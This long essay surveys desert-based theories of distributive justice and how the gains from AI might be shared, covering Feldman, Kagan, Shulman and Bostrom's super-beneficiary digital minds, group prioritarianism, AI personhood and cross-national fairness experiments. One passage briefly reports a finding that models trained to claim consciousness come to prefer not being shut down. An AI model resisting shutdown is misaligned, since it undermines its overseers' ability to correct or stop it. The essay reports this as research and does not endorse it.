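Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, argues that it is unclear whether justicism avoids the repugnant conclusion, and that it has other implausible results. Feldman's own figures illustrate part of the problem. He assigns a value of 200 to the life of a person who deserves and gets 100 units, and seems to assign 2 to a life with one deserved unit. Ten billion lives of the first kind are then worth two trillion. If the people in the crowded world deserve only one unit each, two trillion of them are worth four trillion, so the crowded world is still better.

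Feldman could reply that nobody deserves so little, because everyone deserves a good life simply for being a person. But on the fit formula, that makes it bad to create people whose lives are good but fall well short. Someone who deserves 100 units and gets 30 contributes −40, even though she is glad to be alive. (Population bears on the gains from AI too, since a much richer world could support many more people.)

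### Whether the view is still utilitarian

Wigley objects that Feldman's theory turns out to be the kind of theory it was meant to avoid, in which some acts are wrong however much good they would do. One of his reasons is that Feldman's theory gives justice "lexical priority", meaning that no amount of welfare can make up for a loss of justice.

The weights in the example above don't have this effect, since 400 units for the Haves outweighed 100 for the Have Nots. Feldman can therefore deny that justice always takes priority. But then he must accept that a large enough pleasure justifies giving more goods to the thieves, which is what Rawls objected to. If he raises the weights until no pleasure is large enough, justice becomes a fixed limit on what we may do, and the total no longer determines anything important. Choosing different weights can't solve this problem, because with any finite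 weight, a large enough pleasure would still justify injustice.

Wigley's other reason is that the value of justice in Feldman's theory is entirely derivative. It seems good for the Have Nots to get the goods because the goods are owed to them. If so, what people owe each other explains what is good, but a consequentialist wants to explain obligations in terms of the good.

Feldman can concede this and still disagree with Rawls about what to do. Suppose that cheating one worker out of his pay is the only way to stop an employer from cheating five equally deserving workers out of theirs. Someone who believes in fixed limits would refuse to cheat anyone, but someone who maximises a desert-adjusted total would cheat the one, because fewer people would then miss out on what they deserve. The theory is still consequentialist in that sense, though many people will think it is wrong to cheat the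 one worker.

### Making people more deserving

If the aim is to match welfare to desert, we can change either one. In *Deservingness Transfers*, Skarsaune imagines two people on a desert island, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice. We can't change how happy they are. We can make Nasty a bit more virtuous by arranging for him to find Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, but only if we also let Nice find *The Art of the Deal*, which will make him a bit less virtuous.

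Suppose Nasty has 10 units of welfare and deserves 1, while Nice has 1 and deserves 10. Skow's formula gives a total of about 6.7. If the books raise what Nasty deserves to 2 and lower what Nice deserves to 9, the total rises to 7.9. Giving Nice one more unit of welfare instead would raise it only to 7.6. So the formula ranks improving Nasty and corrupting Nice, who is good and unhappy, above helping Nice.

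Richard Arneson, who defends a view like Feldman's, anticipated a similar objection. He replied that it is valuable in itself for people to be deserving, so we shouldn't make them less so merely to improve the fit. This reply doesn't help here, because Nasty gains as much desert as Nice loses. Arneson also suggested that we may be unable to affect how deserving someone else is. Skarsaune answers that this rules out virtue, good deeds and effort as grounds for desert, since parents and teachers influence all of them. Without those grounds, the view would lose most of what made desert attractive.

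A desert theorist could forbid such interference. Skarsaune thinks this leads to a problem like Wigley's, because once we forbid corrupting people regardless of the effect on the total, it is hard to see why we shouldn't forbid breaking promises or stealing in the same way.

The objection seems even stronger if people deserve benefits for what they contribute, because contribution depends heavily on the chances that other people give us. A government that couldn't tax a few very rich families could improve the fit between benefits and desert by giving those families' children the best research jobs, so that they contributed more, and keeping poor children out of those jobs. People who care about desert wouldn't consider that an improvement.

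### Kagan's mountains

Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) is the most detailed study of the value of desert, with 203 graphs. On a typical graph, the horizontal axis measures a person's welfare, and the vertical axis measures how good it is, as far as desert is concerned, that she has that much. The line rises to a peak at the level she deserves and then falls. More deserving people have peaks further to the right.

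On this view, it is bad for people to have more than they deserve as well as less, but value may fall faster in one direction than the other. Kagan thinks that when someone deserves a good life, it is better to give her 5 units too many than 5 too few, and that the difference grows as she becomes more deserving. For someone who deserves to suffer, it is better for him to have too little welfare than too much. Kagan has moral virtue in mind, but his graphs can also represent desert based on contribution.

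The peak marks what Kagan calls absolute desert, which depends only on the person herself. Comparative desert depends on how people do relative to one another, given what each deserves. If two nurses each deserve 10 units and have 8, both have less than they absolutely deserve, but comparative desert is satisfied. Raising only one of them to 10 improves absolute desert but worsens comparative desert. If one nurse has 15 and this can't be changed, raising the other to 15 improves comparative desert, although she absolutely deserves only 10.

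For Kagan, comparative desert is fully satisfied when everybody is the same vertical distance below their own peak. He rejects Aristotle's rule of proportion, which would keep people's welfare in the same ratio as their desert. If B is in 10 units of pain that we can't relieve, and A is twice as deserving, the rule seems to require that A suffer 20 units of pain. If A deserves nothing and has nothing, the rule seems to be satisfied whether B has 10 units of welfare or a million.

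A critical review of the book defends ratios. The reviewer thinks the trouble with negative numbers is solvable, and points out that we don't give up long division just because we can't divide by zero. Proportionality is also central to how we think about punishment, taxation and self-defence, so we would lose a lot by giving it up.

Kagan has also proposed replacing equality with desert as an ideal. Weber explains Kagan's reasoning in *Should Desert Replace Equality?*. When we want to help the worse off of two people, we may be assuming that they are equally deserving. Suppose Amy has 5 units and Bill has 8. If both deserve 10, egalitarians and desert theorists will help Amy. If Amy deserves only 2 because she swindled her customers, an egalitarian will still help her, but a desert theorist will help Bill. Someone who would help Bill may never have cared about equality for its own sake.

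### Dividing more than anyone deserves

Transformative AI could make it possible for everyone to have more than they deserve. Suppose that A deserves 10 units of welfare and B deserves 20, and that there are 300 to divide. Thirty units are enough to satisfy absolute desert. That leaves 270, and the theories disagree about them:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratio of what they deserve | 100 | 200 |
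| Give both the same amount above what they deserve | 145 | 155 |
| Multiply each person's welfare by what they deserve | 0 | 300 |
| Simple fit formula | At least 10 | At least 20 |
| Plain total | Any amount | Any amount |

The plain total is 300 however we divide the 300 units, because they are units of welfare. The fit formula helps even less, because it gives a total of 30 for every division that meets both people's deserts, and would still give 30 if we threw the other 270 units away.

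Kagan's answer depends on how steep the mountains are. Suppose that, beyond the peak, each extra unit reduces value by 1 for A and by 0.8 for B, who is more deserving. If all 300 units have to go to someone, comparative desert gives A 130 and B 170, because each is then 120 in value below their peak. Absolute desert favors giving A 10 and B 290, which reduces the combined loss from 240 to 216. So the two kinds of desert can support very different divisions when there is a lot to share.

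If we don't have to hand out everything, absolute desert favours stopping at 30. Kagan accepts that more happiness can be bad in terms of desert, even for good people: "At a certain point, enough is enough." But as Skarsaune notes, Kagan also counts welfare as good in itself. If each extra unit adds 1 in welfare value and subtracts 0.8 in desert value, it is still worth giving.

The reviewer of Kagan's book doubts that there is any loss, because there are limits to how much a bad person should suffer, but it is less clear why there should be a limit on a good person's happiness. This seems right to me. If a cheap AI-designed drug gives an ordinary, slightly selfish man 30 more healthy years than he deserves, it is hard to see anything bad in that unless someone else has to go without.

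Arrhenius describes a way to remove the loss, which is to hold that justice requires people to have at least as much as they deserve, and nothing beyond that. This view is most natural when people are deserving because of their needs, since a need can be fully met. Another principle, such as a utilitarian or egalitarian one, would then have to divide the 270 units.

All of this assumes that 10 and 20 are the right numbers. Arrhenius points out that defenders of these theories have not shown how to work out how much welfare people should have from how deserving they are. Without such a method, nobody can tell whether AI would take people past their peaks. The peaks might also rise as the economy grows. If A deserved 10 units when the economy produced 30, he may deserve 100 when it produces 300. But then what he deserves depends on how much there is to share, so his desert is a ratio rather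 than an absolute amount. Hurka would welcome this, because he thinks economic desert is entirely comparative.

Skow's formula also leads to the ratio. The total is largest when one more unit would add the same amount whoever received it. When A has 100 units and B has 200, one more unit would add 10/110 if it went to A and 20/220 if it went to B, and both equal one eleventh. If we are dividing money and welfare rises with the logarithm of money, fixed weights of 10 and 20 give the same result for people who start with nothing. A desert-adjusted total can therefore follow Aristotle's rule.

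The choice between the ratio and the equal excess matters more as the gains grow. With 3,000 units, the ratio gives A 1,000 and B 2,000, while the equal excess gives them 1,495 and 1,505. Under the ratio, B's advantage grows with the economy, but under the equal excess it stays at 10 units, so desert hardly affects how they live.

Which is more plausible probably depends on where the extra units came from. If A and B produced all 300 and B contributed twice as much, there is no reason to stop rewarding her at 20. If they produced 30 and machines that nobody deserves to own produced the rest, B's larger contribution gives her no better claim to the 270 than A has. Many people would then share the 270 equally, though their reason would be a belief in equality rather than desert. Experiments can test how many people treat earned and unearned gains differently.

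Kagan's worry about zero also becomes practical if machines take over most work. Suppose A can no longer contribute anything, and so deserves nothing on the basis of contribution, while B still deserves 20. Dividing 300 units in proportion to desert gives B all of them, whereas giving each person the same amount above what he deserves gives A 140 and B 160.

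## Artificial minds as recipients

If machines come to do nearly all the work, they might have a claim to a share of the gains. Unlike spreadsheets, some future AI systems may have lives that can go well or badly for them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine digital minds with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions. They use "super-beneficiary" for a mind that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than any person can, and "super-patient" for one with a higher moral status than a person, whose interests count for more even when they are no stronger.

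### Nine routes to more welfare

Shulman and Bostrom give nine reasons to think that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries:

- Anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly, so digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime.
- They need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month can run ten digital minds for a year, it buys 120 times as much life.
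- Computer signals travel much faster than nerve signals, so a digital mind could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit how long people enjoy anything. Engineers could leave these limits out.
- The most intense pleasures could be stronger. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, but no single meal matters as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures.
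- If welfare means getting what you want, a digital mind could want something very easy to get, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.
- It could also want things with superhuman strength, though nobody has an agreed way to compare the strength of desires between minds.
- If welfare includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue, a digital mind could have more of each than any person.
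- Minds could come in any size. If welfare grows faster than cost as minds get bigger, a few giant minds would be best. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would be. It would be a coincidence if human size were the best.

Several of these depend on a particular theory of welfare, but the low cost of living matters on almost any theory that counts digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, objects that the first reason, copying, doesn't fit the definition of a super-beneficiary. A billion copies with ordinary abilities may have a lot of welfare in total, but none of them is a super-beneficiary. The difference matters because someone who would refuse to feed one insatiable creature might still send food to the larger of two hungry towns. A mind that runs faster is a better example of a super-beneficiary, since that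 one mind gets all the extra years.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", which he considered an objection to the theory. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one, but pointed out that large numbers of beings lead to similar results.

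Diminishing marginal utility favoured the poor when only people were sharing the gains, but it does little to protect people's share when digital minds can multiply. Suppose a digital mind costs $100 a year to run and has 5 units of welfare. On the logarithmic measure, a woman on $1,000 a year has about 6.9 units, more than the digital mind. But her $1,000 would run ten digital minds, with 50 units in total.

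Someone maximising total benefit can keep starting new minds, and each one adds as much as the first. Each dollar spent this way adds 0.05 units, more than it would add for anyone with over $20 a year. Maximising the total therefore leaves each person with at most $20 a year, which nobody can live on. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian should transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once people are no longer useful.

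Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Suppose a country pays 350 million residents a basic income of $20,000 each, at a cost of $7 trillion a year. If 35 billion digital minds gain an equal right to it, the same budget gives everyone just under $200. That would run a digital mind for almost two years, but a person living on it would starve. To prevent this, the government would have to favour people over digital minds with equal or greater needs, or limit copying.

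Defenders of favouring humans over artificial minds can say that communities may put their own members first, as states already do. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an AI assistant or administrator might be closer to us socially than a human stranger on the other side of the world. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups.

We could decide never to create super-beneficiaries. If we have duties only to people who already exist, this wrongs nobody. But a strict version of that view also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare, including that of new beings, would see the decision as an enormous waste.

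### Leaving people a ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to people, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving people 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. They also include a coin toss between the first two. They assume that digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as people from the same resources.

| Policy | Total welfare (best possible = 100) | Outcome for people (best possible = 100) |
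|---|---|---|
| Everything to people | 0.1 | 100 |
| Everything to digital minds | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 per cent to people, the rest to digital minds | 99.99 | 90 or more |
| An even chance of either extreme | About 50 | 50 |

The figure of 90 is Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The third policy scores well on total welfare because giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources reduces the total by only about a ten-thousandth. It scores well for people because they can use only so much, and digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer. Before anyone knows which side will prevail, both sides have a reason to prefer this policy to the coin toss. Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right also has a reason to prefer it.

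The agreement would be harder to keep once digital minds outnumbered people and could outvote them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They also suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies or set money aside for the copies' needs.

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for creating digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for people. The test supports limits on reproduction, because governments would probably limit births if anyone could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. It gives less support to designing minds to consent, since many of us would object to parents who engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

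### Sunlight and galaxies

The third policy looks most attractive when there is a lot to share. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that gathering resources in space could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* discusses giving each person an equal fraction of the Sun. If eight billion people shared its output, each would have more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now. If they shared only 0.01 per cent of it, each would still have almost a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now.

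On the logarithmic measure, that smaller share gives a person about 70 per cent of the gain from the larger one. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 per cent is therefore right only if human welfare levels off faster than the logarithm does. That is plausible, because it is hard to see what one person would do with a quarter of the world's power. Getting 70 per cent of the gain would still be better than an even chance of getting nothing.

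A fraction of the Sun is useless to someone who can't collect its energy. One suggestion is to let people choose directly which large projects their fractions support, instead of waiting for the projects to find a way to pay them.

A scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* ends with a much less equal division. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, it turns the distribution of wealth from before artificial general intelligence into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though its members are rich by today's standards. If the rights matched present wealth exactly, someone with $50 billion, about a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, would own about the same fraction of the universe that Shulman and Bostrom's third policy leaves to all of humanity.

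Owning galaxies is hard to defend by desert, since nobody made them. Entitlement doesn't clearly support it either. Nozick himself asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the planet or only the plot. The owners may also be wrong to expect to keep their claims. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took off.

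*Carving up the future* compares a hasty division of space with the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. They negotiated it within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, without maps of the land. The people who lived there had no say. Digital minds would be in a similar position if we divided up the galaxies before those minds existed.

Forethought suggests that we might delay settling space and restrict land grabs there. Anyone who wants the greatest total benefit has good reason to agree, because waiting a century would take up only a tiny part of the billions of years in which someone could use those resources, and by then we might know which beings have welfare.

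### Group Prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a reason to keep resources for humanity that would persuade people who care only about welfare. He notes that, on most theories that consider only welfare, replacing one happy person with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare, makes the world better. Repeating the replacement until no humans are left would then make the world better at every step.

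Giving extra weight to worse-off individuals doesn't rule out replacing people with artificial minds. If someone's welfare counts as its square root, a person with 100 units counts for 10. Ten artificial minds with 10,000 units each would count for 100 apiece, or 1,000 in total.

Hong applies the diminishing weight to groups instead. He adds up the welfare in each group and then applies a function g that rises more and more slowly:

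value = g(welfare of digital minds) + g(welfare of people)

Once the digital minds have an enormous amount of welfare between them, giving them more adds little, and the same resources can do more good for people. Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to people and y the percentage that goes to digital minds, which are again 1,000 times as efficient. If g is the square root, we want to maximise

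√x + √(1000y)

with x + y = 100. The answer is y = 1000x, which gives people about 0.1 per cent. If g is the natural logarithm, people get half.

The result also depends on how many groups there are. Hong leaves a full theory of groups to others, but suggests that the features that define them should help to explain large differences in welfare. By that standard digital minds might belong to many groups, because some of them could differ from each other more than a person differs from a cat, according to Shulman and Bostrom. This is what people would get in each case:

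| Function g | One group of digital minds, 1,000 times as efficient | One group, 10,000 times as efficient | Ten groups, each 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain total) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Logarithm | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |

Group Prioritarianism gives people a reason to expect some share of the universe, but that share can be anything from half to a ten-thousandth. It depends on which function is used, and the theory doesn't specify one. Picking the logarithm because it favours people gives a digital mind no reason to accept the result.

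Hong also sees that the theory can neglect very large groups. Suppose a few royals have 1,000 units of welfare between them, and a huge population with lives barely worth living has a trillion. With the logarithm, 10 more units for the royals count as much as 10 billion more for everyone else. If digital minds were a vast underclass with short, poor lives, the theory could rank small luxuries for humans above relief for the digital minds. Hong accepts some results of this kind for the sake of human survival.

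Hong also holds that we can't compare worlds that contain different groups. Otherwise, splitting a population into two groups by slightly oppressing bald people could count as an improvement. As a result, we can't use his theory to decide whether to create digital minds. If each replacement for a person belonged to an entirely new group, we also couldn't use it to conclude that replacing humanity would make the world worse. Hong replies that in practice we couldn't make every new mind a group of its own.

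### What a machine could deserve

In the three-person economy, the owner of the machines receives 94 of the 100 after automation. If contributors deserve shares based on what they contribute, and the machines are contributors rather than tools, the machines may deserve most of that 94.

What the systems deserve depends on whether we count their contributions together or one by one. Suppose a million copies of a model do the work. Removing all of them would eliminate nearly all the output, but the company could replace any one of them for a few dollars, so each copy's marginal contribution is a few dollars. The copies could therefore produce almost everything while each deserves almost nothing, as with the two labs that finish on the same day.

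It is also unclear who the contributor is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports the philosopher David Chalmers's concern that one widely used model may be many beings with moral status rather than one. If each conversation is a separate being, a payment to the model might reach none of the beings that did the work.

Ellerman would say that an AI system is no more responsible for its work than a gun is for a murder. But unlike a gun, an AI agent plans, chooses between methods and corrects its mistakes. Whether that makes it responsible depends partly on whether it really has beliefs and goals or we just find it convenient to describe it that way. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the view that this is largely an empirical question.

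Developers also shape an AI system's character, but this does not by itself rule out responsibility, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. A better test, in line with Hurka's condition of choice, is whether the system could have declined the work. A system trained so that it could never refuse has not chosen its work, however much it produces.

Whether an artificial mind can deserve a share of the gains is a separate question from whether it is sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views about who can be deserving. On the broadest, having some quality is enough, so a film can deserve its reputation. Other views require self-awareness, which might include dolphins and chimpanzees, or responsibility, which would exclude more beings. A system without feelings could meet the responsibility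 requirement if it chose to do something useful. It is harder to say what would count as rewarding such a system, but if it has goals, it could use money to pursue them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could have a higher status than an animal that feels pain. Rawls counted someone as a person in politics if they had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system without feelings could be a person with valid claims on the rest of us.

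They think an AI system's claims would differ from ours, because AI systems differ from people in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. Even if the system were a person, that wouldn't show that it deserves a share in proportion to its work. On the Rawlsian view, people have claims to a fair share without first having to deserve it.

Real sacrifice is the hardest condition for AI systems to meet. A model that works all night doesn't miss sleep or time with family, so on Hurka's formula it may deserve little. But some digital minds could lose a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, so a mind that could have lived for centuries might exist for a week. If early death is a great loss, such a mind would have a strong claim to more life or to compensation. If people can deserve things for what they have suffered,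 so could the deleted mind's surviving copies.

Animals are a useful comparison because they can suffer but most of us don't hold them responsible for what they do. *Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism, People, and Animals* (Vessel 2021) extends Feldman's theory to animals by ranking them together with people to decide who should get a benefit. For Feldman, desert depends partly on past welfare, so a dog that has spent its life in a cage may have a stronger claim to a comfortable afternoon than a man who has had thousands of them, even if the dog has done nothing to earn it.

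The same theory protects humans less than one might expect when it is applied to digital minds. A super-beneficiary that has already enjoyed a million good years would deserve further pleasure less, but a newly made copy would not, because it has enjoyed nothing yet. Shulman and Bostrom also think a digital mind could have perfect moral motivation from the start, whereas every adult human has done something wrong. If desert depends on moral worth, giving extra weight to deserved benefits would increase the digital minds' share.

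### Whether present systems have welfare

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this applies to existing AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and the ability to observe and plan, have welfare whether or not they are conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's agents lack the two capacities that would make them persons, and doubt that future systems will have these capacities unless someone deliberately builds them in.

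Asking AI systems whether they are sentient doesn't settle the question. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports the conclusion stated in its title. It also describes a finding that models trained to claim consciousness develop preferences that were not in their training data, such as not wanting to be shut down. A system's statements about itself may therefore reflect its training more than its experience.

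Some companies have taken precautions anyway. Anthropic included a welfare assessment when it released its Opus 4 model and lets some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Economic rights would go much further than these inexpensive measures. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can.

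The neuroscientist Anil Seth worries more about crediting AI with consciousness it doesn't have. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists the dangers he sees, including spending scarce resources on AI welfare, exploiting vulnerable users and making AI harder to control and regulate. An AI system with its own money would be harder to control than one that can only leave a conversation.

A sum-maximiser can't ignore digital minds just because they probably have no welfare. Suppose again that, if they have any, they get 1,000 times as much as people from the same resources. If the chance that they have any is 1 per cent, spending on them does ten times as much good on average as spending on people. Spending on people does more good only if the chance is below one in 1,000, and nobody knows how to estimate it that precisely. But if she gives them 99.99 per cent of everything and they turn out to have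 no welfare, almost all of it will do no good.

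## Experiments on earned and unearned rewards

Many arguments about the gains from AI appeal to ordinary judgements, for example that the better worker should get more. Economists have tested how widely people share such judgements by asking them to divide real money between strangers. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Bertil Tungodden and their colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian School of Economics, ran the largest experiments.

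### Six dollars for two workers

In early experiments on fairness, people often divided money that nobody had earned, which economists call "manna from heaven". Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attitudes to inequality* that every common view of fairness recommends splitting such money equally, so researchers can't tell which view participants hold unless participants first earn something.

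Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), recruited 1,334 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each of them three short tasks, such as unscrambling sentences. For each task they paired the workers at random and provisionally assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. A third person with nothing to gain or lose, the spectator, then decided whether to move any of the money, and the workers received whatever the spectator chose.

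Each spectator decided once, under one of three conditions:

- Luck: a lottery had picked the worker with the $6, and the spectator could choose any split in whole dollars.
- Merit: the worker who performed better had the $6, and the spectator had the same choices.
- Cost: a lottery had picked the worker with the $6, and each dollar given to the other worker took two away from the winner. The possible payments were 6 and 0, 4 and 1, 2 and 2, or 0 and 3.

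The researchers didn't announce the payment in advance, so nobody could have worked harder to win it. They measured inequality as the gap between the two payments divided by their sum, which equals the Gini coefficient for two people. Payments of 6 and 0 give 1, payments of 5 and 1 give 0.67, and an equal split gives 0.

They distinguish three views of what is fair. Suppose that Ana produces 20 units that sell for $1 each, while Ben produces 10 units that happen to sell for $4 each. Together they earn $60. If a is what a person produces, p is a price outside that person's control and X is the total, the views recommend these shares for Ana:

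| View | Ana's fair share | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | X / 2 | $30 | $30 |
| Meritocratic | X · a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) | $40 | $20 |
| Libertarian | X · a₁p₁ / (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂) | $20 | $40 |

"Libertarian" here means only that a person leaves earnings as they are, whether the earnings came from work or a lottery. Such a person may never have thought about Nozick's theory of just transfers.

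### Americans and Norwegians

The 2020 experiment had 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, both largely representative of adults by age, gender and region.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally, luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally, merit | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Split equally, cost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Average inequality, all conditions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
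| Meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Replacing luck with merit raised the inequality that spectators accepted by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.01 in the United States and 0.05 in Norway, and neither increase was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Nationality mattered more than politics. Americans who weren't conservative accepted more inequality (0.40) than Norwegian conservatives did (0.32).

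Nobody decided under more than one condition, so the percentages for the three views are estimates for whole populations. Egalitarians are those who split equally even under merit, and libertarians are those who left everything with the lottery winner. Almås and colleagues estimate the share of meritocrats by subtraction. About 84 per cent of Americans gave more to the better worker and about 46 per cent gave more to the luckier one, so roughly 38 per cent must care about the difference between merit and luck.

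Almås and colleagues also argue that their spectators weren't utilitarians. A utilitarian would ignore how the $6 came about, and would share less when sharing destroyed money. The cost condition is an even harder test than they suggest. Suppose each worker has w dollars besides the reward, and welfare rises with the logarithm of money. Leaving the payments at 6 and 0 gives a greater total than 4 and 1 if

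(w + 6) · w > (w + 4)(w + 1)

which is true whenever w is more than 4. It beats 2 and 2 whenever w is more than 2. So unless the workers were almost penniless, a utilitarian who knew nothing else about them should have left the money alone, yet 58 per cent of Americans gave up $2 of the $6 to make the payments equal. Some of them may have reasoned that the missing $2 stayed with the researchers, in which case nobody wasted anything.

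### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The polling company Gallup interviewed them in 2018, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. The spectators had fewer options this time. When changing the payments had no cost, they could leave them at 6 and 0, change them to 4.50 and 1.50, or make them equal.

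In the draft results that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented under the same title, merit raised accepted inequality by 0.26 and the cost of redistributing raised it by 0.05. *A global geography of justice*, a column about the working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, puts accepted inequality at 0.37 for luck, 0.68 for merit and 0.42 for cost, which implies a merit effect of 0.31. In both sets of figures, the effect of merit was at least five times that of cost.

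The countries disagreed mostly about inequality due to luck. Norway accepted the least inequality and China the most. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says that the libertarian view was most common in China and India. He calls meritocracy a Western idea rather than a global one. Countries with higher income per person tend to have a larger share of meritocrats, with a correlation of about 0.62. Almås and colleagues don't know which causes which, since meritocratic institutions may lead people to find them fair, and people who find them fair may vote for them.

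A column in Il Sole 24 Ore estimates that about 50 per cent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians, though these figures are probably rough. The column says that 35 to 40 per cent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality due to luck, whereas AlphaGalileo reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck.

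Chinese spectators who left the money with the lottery winner may not all have thought that chance is a fair way to divide money. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. Spectators who believe that the winner was meant to win may think she deserves the $6, in which case they are dividing the money by desert, though on an unusual basis. In a related experiment on rewards for children, Chinese adults accepted almost as much inequality due to luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none.

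### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

Spectators are impartial because the money isn't theirs. Rawls suggested another way to be impartial, choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position you will have in it. He thought people would then choose to make the worst-off position as good as possible.

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe experiments in which small groups, mostly of students, learned about several principles for distributing income, discussed them and tried to agree unanimously on one. The researchers then assigned each participant an income class at random and paid them accordingly. Over three quarters of the groups chose to maximise the average income as long as nobody fell below a minimum. Far fewer chose the highest average without a minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's principle.

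The popular rule is close to what a utilitarian would choose. Suppose five people can have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90, or of 16, 20, 30, 45 and 79, or of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The first option has the highest average, at 40, and the last has the highest minimum, at 18. The middle option has an average of 38 and keeps everyone above 15. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their income, it also has the highest total utility, at about 17.3, against 17.1 for the first and 15.0 for the last. But the participants chose before anyone had earned anything, so the experiment left little room for desert.

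In later versions of the experiment, participants earned money by correcting spelling, and redistribution did not make them work less when the group had chosen the rule itself. Researchers repeated the original experiment with Polish students, who also favoured a minimum income. However, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Kurki found in 2004 that people consider performance when they divide money that two workers have earned.

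Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied Rawls's idea to an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants. In one game, four players gathered wood from fields with different numbers of trees. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, or help the players with sparse fields. They chose to help the worst off more often if they didn't know which field they would get. Those who didn't know were also more likely to stand by their choice once they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference.

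A larger group harvest doesn't always mean greater total welfare. Suppose an hour of the assistant's time adds 12 trees for a player who has 60, or 8 for a player who has 15. The first choice produces more wood, but on the logarithmic measure the second adds more than twice as much welfare (0.43 against 0.18). People who chose to help the worst off may therefore have been maximising welfare without knowing it. The game resembles the problem of dividing AI's gains in one respect, because no player's effort produced the assistant's help.

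### Credit for work done with AI

In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments in which more than 3,000 participants decided how much to pay various workers. Participants paid less to workers who had used AI, even when the quality of the work was the same, including in an experiment with real gig workers and real money. They said these workers deserved less credit. The cuts were smaller when a contract made it harder to reduce someone's pay.

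In experiments with more than 4,000 people, participants rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task.
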